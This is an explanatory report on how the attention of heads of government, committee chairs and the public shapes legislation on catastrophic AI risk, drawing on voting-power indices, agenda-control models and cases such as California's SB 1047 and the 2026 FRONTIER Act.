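# Elite and mass attention in the governance of catastrophic AI risk

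## What political attention is and who holds it

Political attention is the time and thought that people give to a public issue. It is limited, so attention to one issue leaves less for others. In AI governance, it matters most for catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of human control. To reduce this risk, a government would probably have to deal with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that build it. It might require safety tests before release or negotiate limits with other states. Someone with the power to start such measures must first spend time thinking about the problem.

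Elite attention is the attention of people who can start, block or shape a government decision: leaders, committee chairs, senior officials and their expert staff. Mass attention is the attention of the general public and of legislators who do not control the agenda. A prime minister pays political attention to AI risk by spending an afternoon with AI researchers, and so do a million citizens who each read an article about those researchers, but it is not clear that the two kinds of attention can be added together. The central question is whether a few engaged decision-makers have more influence on what governments do about catastrophic AI risk than large numbers of concerned citizens and ordinary legislators.

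### Why governments run short of attention

The usual starting point is the economist Herbert Simon's essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), which points out that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon thought most of the cost of information falls on the reader, and he suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* costs them, including the cost of reading it (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

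Organisations tend to overlook the limits on their readers' attention. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister and other recipients could cope with the extra messages. An advocacy group that sends a minister one more report on AI risk may be making the same mistake. Simon's test for a new unit in an organisation was whether it absorbs more information than it produces, as only then does it leave everyone else with less to read. A good adviser passes this test, unlike most mailing lists.

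In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner apply Simon's idea to the United States government. They observe that interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics bombard policymakers with information, so policymakers rarely have to look for it and instead struggle to decide which problems can wait.

A large organisation can handle many issues at once by dividing the work. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing, and Congress can send thousands of questions to its committees at the same time. Jones and Baumgartner, borrowing Simon's terms, call this parallel processing. The people at the top work serially, taking up one matter and then the next. Delegation postpones the demands on their attention but doesn't remove them, because leaders still have to supervise the units they delegate to, controversial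 proposals still need debate in the full chamber, and questions that cut across several departments return to the leaders for a decision. AI risk seems to be a clear example of such a cross-departmental question, since it touches defence, trade, intelligence and research funding, and no existing department is responsible for all of it.

This bottleneck means that governments may not respond to a danger in proportion to its size. Jones and Baumgartner argue that a warning that leads to action when the agenda is quiet can have no effect when it is crowded. Leaders also find it very hard to compare dangers across fields. Jones and Baumgartner note that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001 than in the attacks themselves, but that most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to traffic safety for that reason. A leader weighing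 a possible AI catastrophe against this winter's energy prices faces a comparison at least as difficult.

### Attention, salience, knowledge, support and action

Salience is how important people say or show an issue is to them, compared with other issues. It overlaps with attention, and scholars also use "salience" to mean attention. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, a study of how researchers estimate people's political views, distinguishes contextual salience, where important political actors are giving an issue a great deal of attention, from individual salience, where an issue matters especially to some people and less to others. This report uses "salience" only in the individual sense.

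Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020) point out in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* that when pollsters ask which issue is most important, people often name one they have heard a lot about, whether or not it matters to them personally. A jump in the number of people naming AI could therefore reflect a month of headlines rather than greater personal concern. Researchers often cannot ask elites about their priorities at all. Epstein and Segal (2000) note in *Measuring Issue Salience* that scholars have to infer the priorities of US Supreme Court justices from indirect measures, and the same problem applies at least partly to heads of government.

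Attention does not guarantee knowledge either. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's paper on the same panel, divided attention into operations, which Caulfield lists: noticing that something deserves a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it by asking what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from the result. A minister can notice and track an issue but misinterpret it. If advanced AI reminds her of social media, she may hold a dozen meetings about it and produce a policy on harmful content without ever considering loss of control.

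Attention also has a direction, meaning whether a person who attends to an issue favours action on it, opposes it or is undecided. A senator might read the technical reports on loss of control, question company executives about them in detail, and conclude that regulation would only give a rival country the lead. He would be highly attentive to AI risk and still vote against the bills that campaigners support.

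Climate policy offers a real example. In July 2003 Senator James Inhofe, chair of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, argued on the Senate floor for two hours that catastrophic global warming was a hoax. Jones and Baumgartner, who open their book with the speech, judge most of his evidence misleading or wrong. Ranking senators by how much they had spoken about climate change would have put him near the top, alongside senators who wanted the opposite policy.

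Action is a separate matter again. In American government, according to Jones and Baumgartner, it is fairly easy to obtain a hearing and can be extraordinarily difficult to obtain a satisfactory policy. Their data on the second half of the twentieth century bear this out: the issues that worried the public matched closely the issues that Congress discussed, and matched less well the laws that it passed. (The match does not show who was following whom. Congress may have responded to the public, or both may have responded to the news.)

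### The holders, from the top down

**Head of government.** A president or prime minister who attends to AI risk can issue an order, set several departments to work on it at once and raise it with other leaders. In the United States, the president's interest also draws attention in Congress. *The Opportunistic President* (2015), an article drawing on earlier studies, reports that Congress considers over 70% of presidents' issue priorities. But consideration is well short of enactment, and a president cannot pass a statute alone. A leader also cannot supply the technical detail or stay with one subject for long.

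**Party leaders and committee chairs** give hearings and debate time to the issues that have their attention. Many are also gatekeepers, meaning that a proposal needs their consent to go further, so their hostility or lack of interest can end a bill that most of their colleagues would have supported. They cannot force a majority to vote for the bills they bring forward, and they do not run the agencies that would carry them out.

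**Senior officials**, who rank below politicians, head agencies and advise ministers. An official who takes AI risk seriously can issue guidance under existing law, move staff and money within a budget, and decide which memos reach the minister. But the official cannot create new legal powers or shield a decision from political backlash if it proves unpopular.

Legislation also needs the attention of expert staff, the committee staff and civil service specialists who turn "do something about dangerous AI" into a workable draft that defines a covered model, a threshold and a penalty. John Kingdon, who interviewed participants in Washington policymaking, found a division of labour. In SuperSummary's account of his findings, a visible group that includes the president and prominent members of Congress affects which subjects are on the agenda, while a hidden group of academics, career officials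 and congressional staff affects which alternatives are considered. Staff who understand AI risk well may still spend years working on something else because no one in the visible group has asked them to work on it.

In this report, a **backbencher** is a member of the US Congress or of a parliament who holds no ministerial, party-leadership or committee-chair post. Backbenchers can ask questions, sign letters and introduce bills, and they cast most of the votes on a measure. They don't control whether a vote is held, so a measure that a hundred of them favour may never reach the floor.

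The **attentive public** is the minority of citizens who follow politics closely and address politicians by writing to them, attending meetings or publishing articles. Legislators learn from them that an issue has a following. These citizens have no formal power beyond their own votes, and a politician may reasonably doubt that they speak for the district.

**General public.** Everyone else can apply electoral pressure if enough of them care enough about the issue to change their vote. This pressure is imprecise, since a ballot cannot specify a testing regime for frontier models. Kingdon, again in SuperSummary's account, found that public opinion limited what politicians thought possible more than it pushed particular items forward. That limit would still matter for AI risk, because a public that regards the danger as absurd makes the job harder for every other holder of political attention.

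### Why these are different resources

The kinds of attention described above mostly cannot substitute for one another. Public worry alone does not produce a draft bill, and even an excellent committee staffer cannot threaten a senator with losing the next election. A campaign with plenty of one kind of attention may be held up entirely by the lack of another, and the missing kind probably changes as a proposal moves from first mention to final vote.

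Elite attention is also scarcer than mass attention. A country has one head of government and perhaps a few dozen people whose consent a major AI law would need, and their diaries fill up months ahead. Mass attention is plentiful in total because there are millions of citizens, but each has very little to spare for AI after work, family and other news.

All political attention fades, but at different speeds. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, notes that a recession or a pandemic can take voters' minds off immigration even when nothing about immigration has changed. The same crises can distract leaders, who also lose office. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, which follows Kingdon, describes a window for policy change that opens briefly when a problem, a policy idea and favourable politics coincide. Expertise probably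 lasts longer, until the experts leave their jobs. The policies and agencies that attention produces can last longest. As Jones and Baumgartner explain, a government can adopt a policy and create an agency to run it, and the agency can carry on for decades without the subject returning to the leaders' agenda. If a president spent a few weeks founding an institution, it could in principle outlast years of public concern.

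One kind of attention can also turn into another, but more easily in some directions than in others. A president who gives a speech on AI risk gets press coverage within hours. Public concern needs a way to reach officials, such as an election, a newspaper that the minister reads, or a meeting with an organised group, and each of these conveys some concerns and leaves out others. A committee chair can assign an aide to the subject immediately, but the aide may need a year to become competent in it.

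### Widening the conflict

Turning elite attention into mass attention also changes the balance of forces in a conflict. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, E. E. Schattschneider (1957) reasoned that each new participant changes this balance, whatever that participant does. The winning side therefore has a reason to keep the matter private, while the losing side has a reason to take it to the public and ask the government for help. *The Politics of Presidential Agendas* notes that scholars have long followed his later work in treating presidents as key actors in widening conflicts, a role that gives one office-holder a good deal of say over who else joins in.

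Suppose a few officials, company lawyers and safety researchers are negotiating a rule on frontier models. If the companies are getting their way, the researchers may want newspapers and voters involved. But the newcomers will bring their own concerns, perhaps jobs or children's use of chatbots, and the researchers may find themselves in a larger argument about a different subject. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any cause came from bigger, irrelevant conflicts that take away the public's attention and loyalty, rather than from a direct attack by opponents. He offered his account as a way of looking at politics and said that such a thing could not be proved. It predicts that mass attention will change the outcome of a fight over AI rules, but not which side will gain.

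### Why anyone counts attention

Donors, campaign groups and companies that lobby on AI have limited money and staff, so they have to decide whom to talk to. The same budget might pay for a year of work with one committee's staff, short meetings with a hundred backbenchers, or a modest advertising campaign. It is hard to judge their success by the laws that result, because laws come rarely and late, and many people can claim credit for them. Signs of attention appear much sooner, and outsiders can count some of them, such as speeches that mention loss of control, hearings, signatures on a statement, and answers to a poll.

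Such counts take little effort and show whether a subject is spreading. But they give a backbencher's single remark the same weight as a committee chair's decision to hold a hearing, and they count opponents together with allies unless someone has recorded whether each person is supportive or opposed. A group that uses the total to guide its work will tend to look for the people who are easiest to add, who are seldom the busiest.

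## Why attention counts for more in some offices

Counting a backbencher and a committee chair equally assumes that they have equal influence on the result. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) introduced a way to measure how unequal that influence is, calculating each member's share of power from a legislature's rules alone. They were concerned that the mathematics of a voting system could hide a bias its designers had not intended.

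### The pivotal voter

If voters join a bill's supporters one at a time, the pivotal voter is the one who makes the group large enough to pass it. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a person's power as the share of all possible joining orders in which that person is pivotal. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes this as the chance of being the last member added to a coalition that needs every member to win. The last member has leverage because everyone who has already joined needs that person and may offer concessions.

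*Sequential Coalitions*, a set of university lecture slides, has an example in which three voters, A, B and C, have 7, 5 and 4 votes, and a motion needs 11 to pass.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7, 12 | B |
| A, C, B | 7, 11 | C |
| B, A, C | 5, 12 | A |
| B, C, A | 5, 9, 16 | A |
| C, A, B | 4, 11 | A |
| C, B, A | 4, 9, 16 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so it has two-thirds of the power with only 44% of the votes. B and C have one-sixth each. Their nine combined votes are too few to pass anything without A, while A needs only one of them. B's extra vote gives it no more power than C.

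A small voter can also have as much power as a large one. *Voting power*, a post on the mathematics blog Numbers and Shapes, gives the example of a body whose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes. Any two of them make a majority, so each is pivotal in two of the six orders in which they could vote and has a third of the power.

### A president, a senator and a representative

A bill becomes law in the United States if a majority of each house passes it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. The 1954 paper is usually quoted as putting the power of one president, one senator and one representative in the ratio 350 : 9 : 2. A rough calculation gives nearly the same ratio.

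If the president, 96 senators and 435 representatives of 1954 join a bill's supporters in random order, both chambers fill up at about the same rate because they are large. The bill cannot pass until about half the members have joined, and once two-thirds have joined, it passes whatever the president does. The president is pivotal, meaning that his support makes the bill pass, if his turn comes between those two points. The chance of that is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. The remaining 5/6 divides about evenly between the chambers, so the chance that the pivotal member is in a given chamber is about 5/12. The chance is then 5/12 ÷ 96, or about 0.0043, for each senator and 5/12 ÷ 435, or about 0.00096, for each representative. The ratio of president to senator to representative is therefore about 348 : 9 : 2.

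So a president has about 174 times the power of a representative and 38 times that of a senator. A senator has more power than a representative by this measure only because fewer people share the Senate's power. The Mathematics Democracy Institute did the full computation for the present Congress, with 100 senators, and put the president's share of power at 16%.

The same page shows that these figures depend heavily on the choice of index. The main alternative, the Banzhaf index, counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given person left, regardless of the order in which people joined. On that measure the president has 4% of the power, the Senate 33% and the House 63%. Per person, the ratio is roughly 55:5:2, so the president has as much power as 28 representatives, rather than 174 on the Shapley–Shubik index. The two indices differ similarly for the UN Security Council, where a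 permanent member has about 100 times the power of a temporary member on the Shapley–Shubik index and about ten times on the Banzhaf index.

The ranking of offices by power depends much less on the choice of index than the ratios between them do. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers 2017) proves that the president ranks above a senator, and a senator above a representative, on every power index in a very broad family. The proof compares how often each kind of player is decisive in coalitions of each size. If one player is decisive at least as often as another at every size, no way of weighting the sizes can reverse their order. Only the vice president's rank relative to a representative depends on the index.

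It seems safe to conclude that an hour of a president's attention to AI risk is worth more than an hour of a representative's, if both hours change their minds by the same amount. Voting theory can't settle whether it is worth 28 times as much or 174 times as much.

### What the index leaves out

This index gives a newly elected representative and the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same score, since each casts one floor vote. Most bills never reach a vote, so the index misrepresents their influence by leaving out everything that happens before that stage.

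Napel and Widgrén describe two camps of researchers who study power in institutions. One uses power indices, which model voters with no preferences who form coalitions to carry out unspecified policies. The other models the actual procedure and what each participant wants. The Shapley value's assumption that voters join a coalition in random order raises a related difficulty. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel 2018) shows that the index equals a voter's chance of being pivotal only if votes are exchangeable, which means roughly that any group of a given size is as likely to vote yes as any other group of that size. Parties break this condition, because 200 members of one party are far more likely to all vote yes than 200 members picked at random.

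The largest omission is agenda control, the power to decide what comes to a vote and in what form. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, explain the standard model, in which Congress proposes and the president can only accept or refuse. In an invented example, an AI bill's strictness can run from 0 to 10, existing law is at 2, and the president wants 4. He will sign anything from 2 to 6, because it is at least as close to 4 as existing law is. A committee chair who wants 5 proposes 5 and gets it. If she wants 9, she proposes 6, which leaves the president no better off than under existing law. If she wants 1, she proposes nothing, because the president would refuse any change she would welcome.

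In this model the proposer does very well and the veto does little more than protect its holder against a worse law, which is nearly the opposite of what the ratio 350 : 9 : 2 suggests. McCarty and Poole tested the model on the years 1961 to 1986, using roll-call votes to estimate where presidents, legislators and bills stood on a left-right scale. They found strong evidence for its basic structure but rejected several of its predictions. They suggest that presidents may also influence the agenda, or that Congress may not know exactly what a president will accept.

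A president who uses the veto nearly always wins. McCarty and Poole count 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 to 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7%. Cameron, who studies veto bargaining, thinks that legislators' weakening of bills in advance to avoid a veto may be more significant than the bills that presidents kill or the concessions that they extract.

Within Congress, a bill can first be stopped in committee. The leadership refers a bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and if the chair schedules neither a hearing nor a vote, the bill usually goes no further. A majority of the House can force it out by signing a discharge petition, but members rarely manage this. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast traced part of the committees' power to the end of the legislative process. As *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* explains, both houses must pass a bill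 in identical form before it goes to the president. Senior committee members have often negotiated that final text, which gives them another chance to remove what the floor has added.

Party leaders then decide whether a bill reaches the floor. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party in the House works like a cartel, whose leaders keep off the floor any bill that most of their own party opposes, even if a majority of the whole House would pass it. An AI safety bill with solid support from the minority and from a third of the majority could fail this way without a recorded vote against it. George Tsebelis, who generalised the point across countries, uses the term "veto players" for those whose agreement is needed to change policy. He argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous and their preferences diverge.

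Shapley and Shubik remark in a footnote that when a proposal needs the approval of several bodies, making one of them easier to obstruct increases its share of the power. A committee is very easy to obstruct when one person can stall it by not scheduling a date.

### Adding attention up, or multiplying chances

These considerations suggest two ways of weighing political attention. The simpler one is a weighted sum:

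total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here *a* is how strongly each person favours action, negative for opponents, and *w* is the weight of that person's office, which might come from a power index. Weighting people this way improves on a raw count, but it treats them as substitutes for one another. With the weights from 1954, about 174 enthusiastic representatives would make up for an indifferent president, although 174 votes are not a majority of the House.

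The other model is a chain of gates. A bill has to get past a committee, the leaders who control the floor, the other chamber and the president, and a refusal at any of these stops it. If each gate has its own chance of opening and the chances are independent, the chance of a law is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI bill. Three gatekeepers are each as likely to approve as to refuse, and the fourth, the holdout, will probably refuse.

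| Situation | Three other gates | Holdout | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 each | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| A campaign wins over the holdout | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Broad pressure moves the others | 0.8 each | 0.1 | 0.0512 |
| Both happen | 0.8 each | 0.5 | 0.256 |

Winning over the holdout multiplies the chance of a law by five. Broad pressure multiplies it by about four, even though it shifts three people by a total of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the holdout. An unweighted sum of these shifts would make the broad campaign look more than twice as successful, but under the chain model it is slightly less successful.

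An extra percentage point matters more at a gate where approval is less likely because it is a larger proportional gain. At the holdout's gate, it adds 0.00125 to the chance of a law, five times what it adds at any of the others. Even if approval at the other three gates were certain, the chance of a law would be only 0.1, because the holdout would still refuse nine times in ten.

Targeting the holdout wins only narrowly in the example, and small changes reverse the ranking, so it does not follow that campaigners should always do it. If the holdout moves only to 0.4, the chance of a law is 0.05 and broad pressure does better. Broad pressure also does better if it lifts the others to 0.86 instead of 0.8. The model also leaves out the effort each strategy takes. Someone at 0.1 often has a reason for opposing the law. Moving that person to an even chance may take more work than moving three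 undecided colleagues, or the office's position may not change until that person leaves.

The holdout may have enough information but different priorities. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument, that talk of AI causing human extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now. They find weak points in it, including a lack of evidence that such talk has driven investment and hype. But a committee chair who accepts the argument has a view about priorities, which another briefing on how a model might escape human control doesn't address.

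The last row of the table is perhaps the most useful. It shows that winning over the holdout adds more when the others are further along, and vice versa. Winning over the holdout adds 0.05 when the others are at 0.5 and about 0.205 when they are at 0.8.

### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if the decision at each gate is independent of the earlier ones. In a legislature these decisions are closely related, because sponsors write bills with the later gatekeepers in mind, as the agenda-control model predicts. Cameron calls this tempering. By the time a bill reaches the president, it has often lost the provisions he objected to, so he is more likely to sign it than an AI bill picked at random.

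Multiplying the starting figures can give the wrong chance of a law. If the holdout approves only bills that everyone else approves, the chance is 0.1, eight times the figure from multiplication. If the holdout approves only bills that the others reject, the chance is zero. The same four figures are compatible with any chance between these two.

Dependence between the gates can also change the advice. If they overlap completely, so that any bill acceptable to the holdout is acceptable to the rest, pressure on the others alone achieves nothing. But a broad campaign may also move the holdout, because he reads the same newspapers or faces the same voters. If the campaign that lifts the other three to 0.8 also lifts him from 0.1 to a little over 0.12, it becomes the better choice. People who favour quiet briefings and people who favour public campaigns may disagree largely about whether a public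 campaign would move the holdout by those two percentage points.

An accident or a change of majority may also open one of Kingdon's policy windows and change the probabilities at several or even all of the gates at once.

Finally, a measure may be able to pass as part of another bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of Congress tried in late 2026 to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as something it has to pass. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader both supported adding such limits. A provision attached to a must-pass bill avoids some of the steps at which it could be blocked on its own.

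### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including safety testing and a way to shut a model down. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but it did not become law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Public opinion seemed to favour the bill, though the results depended on how pollsters described it. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, found a clear majority in favour after telling respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency and the threat of heavy fines on small start-ups, and found more people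 against than for. Each side complained about the other's wording. Neither result shows that many Californians would have changed their vote for governor over the bill, and most had probably not heard of it before the pollster explained it.

The chain model fits this case better than the weighted sum. California's rules resemble the federal ones, with two chambers, a veto and an override by two-thirds of each house, so the calculation above gives the governor about a sixth of the power. Adding up the weighted support of a favourable legislature and an opposed governor would have given the bill a comfortable total. But California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than forty years, so the governor has more power in practice than the index indicates.

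Newsom had also given the subject some thought, and he opposed this particular bill. His veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones went unregulated, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

The independence assumption fits this case less well. Some legislators may have voted for the bill more readily because they expected the governor to veto it, in which case the wide margins overstated their support. The veto also affected the next bill. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill centred on published safety plans and incident reports, and Newsom signed it. Wiener had moved towards Newsom's position, much as the agenda-control model predicts.

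The veto of SB 1047 can't show how often a single office decides whether a bill becomes law. People remember that bill because it reached the governor, while a bill that a committee chair never schedules leaves little to study.

### The Obernolte–Trahan package

The federal case concerns points much earlier in the process at which a bill can be stopped. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes Obernolte as a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI who chairs the House Task Force on AI. His technical understanding and the bill's bipartisan sponsorship were not enough to move it forward.

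The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. As one bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into eleven bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Under the chain model this was sensible, because a bill that needs eight committees can fail at any of them. Even with an independent 80% chance at each, it would get through all eight only about one time in six. Splitting the package lets the easier parts go ahead but risks leaving the hardest part on its own.

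That is roughly what happened. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July. Saxena's article gives the number as eleven in one place but elsewhere mentions only the bills assigned to that committee, so the count is unclear. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December.

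The part that deals with catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By November the bill had eleven co-sponsors from both parties.

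The FRONTIER Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where in September it was still waiting for a hearing. The committee can work quickly when its chair wants it to. At one meeting in 2026 it sent 17 bills to the full House, including one to protect families from the energy costs of AI data centres, which it approved by 44 votes to 0, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which it approved by 52 to 0. The meeting may have taken place before the FRONTIER Act existed, so it doesn't show that the committee passed over the bill. It does show that the committee can advance AI bills about electricity prices, on which the chair, the members and the president already agreed.

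The draft also included a provision that probably made some gates easier to pass and others harder. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed it, federal law would override state laws on how companies build AI models. According to Trahan's office, this would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena says this provision drew the most opposition. A sponsor who drops it may gain votes among Democrats but lose them among Republicans, so a sponsor cannot change the bill to suit one gate without affecting the others.

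Having many concerned legislators was not enough to secure a House vote. In September, 107 House Democrats, about a quarter of the chamber, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but he refused to call the House back for an emergency session. One of the signatories, Sam Liccardo of California, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill come to the floor.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November midterm elections, which gave them control from January over which bills advance. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite reporting by Politico, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, the member with the AI degree, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits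 for AI systems that help to build their successors. Six months after the draft appeared, its safety provisions were still a proposal. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

Trahan's own party will then choose the chairs and control the floor, which should raise the odds at both stages, though perhaps not everywhere. Lau and colleagues also mention a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A Republican president also keeps the veto. Democrats will have about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but an override in full chambers takes 290 and 67. Without the votes of roughly thirty House Republicans and eleven Republican senators, they would still need his signature.

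## Measuring the attention of heads of government and committee chairs

A bill on frontier AI needs a committee chair's time and usually the president's signature, so its supporters want to know how much thought these people give to catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't observe that directly, so researchers estimate it from speeches, which anyone can count, and from how office-holders use their time, staff and authority, which is better evidence but harder to observe.

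### Counting the sentences in a speech

Each year a head of government gives a few speeches that cover the full range of policy. American presidents deliver the State of the Union address to Congress. In Britain ministers write the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of Parliament. Many leaders also address the UN General Assembly in September. Departments and advisers compete to get their subjects into these speeches, so the space a subject gets is a rough sign of its priority.

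The Comparative Agendas Project, an international network of researchers, sorts speeches, laws and hearings by topic. Its *CAP Codebook* has 21 major topics and 220 subtopics. Researchers at its American branch have sorted the State of the Union addresses back to Harry Truman's in 1948.

*State of the Union Address Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2015) describes how to measure the share of a speech that a president gives to each topic. A coder first splits the speech into "quasi-statements" at full stops, semicolons and question marks. A long sentence claiming progress on low-income housing, the minimum wage and natural resources, with semicolons between them, therefore counts as three statements. The coder then marks whether each statement has any policy content and gives those that do exactly one topic code. If six of 300 statements with policy content concern energy,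 energy's share of the speech is 2%.

The Policy Agendas Project's coding scheme works badly for AI, which is not one of its 21 major topics. Its *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* tells coders to choose the main policy area and ignore the instrument, so a change to the tax deduction for mortgages counts as mortgage policy, not tax policy. Under the same rule, a sentence about electricity for data centres would probably go under energy, and one about AI lessons under education. A researcher interested in catastrophic risk has to reread the text and add a separate code, defined tightly enough for different coders to apply it in the same way. Consistency is hard even with the standard topics, and *CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) warns of "coding drift" as projects in different countries fit their own national policies into a uniform scheme.

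The State of the Union data include columns for the president's party, divided government and whether the president delivered the address aloud, but not for whether the president supports or opposes action on the topic or has promised to act on it.

### Whether speeches predict laws

Cavari, Mate and Sebők (2024), in *Staying on the democratic script*, describe two ways of checking whether politicians keep their word. One follows individual pledges, such as George H. W. Bush's promise of no new taxes. The other compares the emphasis each topic gets in a speech with the emphasis it gets later, for example in the budget. Topic coding suits the second method, but a campaigner who wants a particular law usually cares more about pledges.

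Cavari and colleagues used a machine-learning model to code nearly 2 million sentences from 16,523 speeches by presidents from Truman to Trump. The mix of topics in the annual address correlated strongly with the mix in presidents' everyday remarks. The address therefore seems a fair guide to what a president will talk about, though this comparison doesn't measure what presidents do. Cavari and colleagues also review earlier research and report that presidents usually follow the address with policy action. The evidence on laws is weaker, since Congress considers most presidential priorities but enacts far fewer.

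Even a correlation with laws would be hard to interpret. Presidents use the address to support bills that Congress is already considering, some of which would have passed anyway. They also use it to threaten vetoes, in which case more sentences on a topic may mean a lower chance of a law. A president's priorities can also change after the speech. Bush spent most of his January 1990 address on domestic matters, but after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, the crisis became his main concern. A serious AI accident could change a president's priorities just as quickly.

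The King's Speech is easier to check because it announces the government's programme of bills. In the July 2024 speech, the British government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but the session's list of bills included none on AI. A coder who counted only the promise would have recorded attention to frontier AI and missed how little the government had committed to do.

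### How much of recent speeches concerned AI

President Trump's State of the Union address of February 2026 devoted about 200 of its 10,600 words to AI, or just under 2%, according to Axios' *Trump goes quiet on AI in State of the Union address* (2026). He announced a plan to make technology companies supply the electricity for their own data centres and mentioned the first lady's work on AI education, but apparently said nothing about catastrophic risk.

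Trump devoted a larger share of his UN speech of 22 September to AI. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* gives the speech's length as 5,230 words. The extracts on AI in RedState's *Trump* (2026) come to about 325 words and omit part of the passage, so AI took up at least 6% of the speech, more than three times the February share. But he used the time to reject international control of AI, and he compared warnings about its dangers to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). A topic code would put him in the same category as UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026), has described runaway AI as an existential threat and called for cooperation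 against it.

Even simple counts of mentions can differ. Axios found two references to AI in the State of the Union, while Kliger (2026), in *What Trump Did and Didn't Say About AI*, found three, perhaps because Axios counted separate remarks about the first lady's work as one.

Keyword searches are consistent, but they can miss a whole subject. Medill on the Hill points out that Trump spent about ten minutes of the same address on immigration without once using the word "immigrant". A search for "artificial intelligence" now has a similar problem, because Trump told the UN that American government documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on. If officials comply, a keyword count would wrongly suggest that the government lost interest in AI in the autumn of 2026. Automatic topic labels can miss a subject too. Factbase gave the UN speech seven topic labels, none of which was AI,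 although it listed "Superintelligence" among the names and things mentioned.

### Diaries, summits, staff and hearings

Official diaries are the most direct record of a leader's time. Roll Call's Factbase site keeps a calendar of the US president's day, and British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. A researcher can calculate the share of meetings that were on AI. But an entry such as "technology executives" doesn't show what the meeting was about, and the diaries omit many conversations.

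Two conversations that Trump had with technology executives in a single week were unlikely to appear in a published diary. He met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, according to an unnamed source cited in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. On 14 September he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

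Convening a summit, as Rishi Sunak did on AI safety in 2023, takes a leader's time and carries political risk, because other governments may refuse to come and reporters will ask what it achieved. Announcing an event requires much less of a leader than holding it. In mid-September, for example, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of AI companies to the White House, but at first the meeting had no date.

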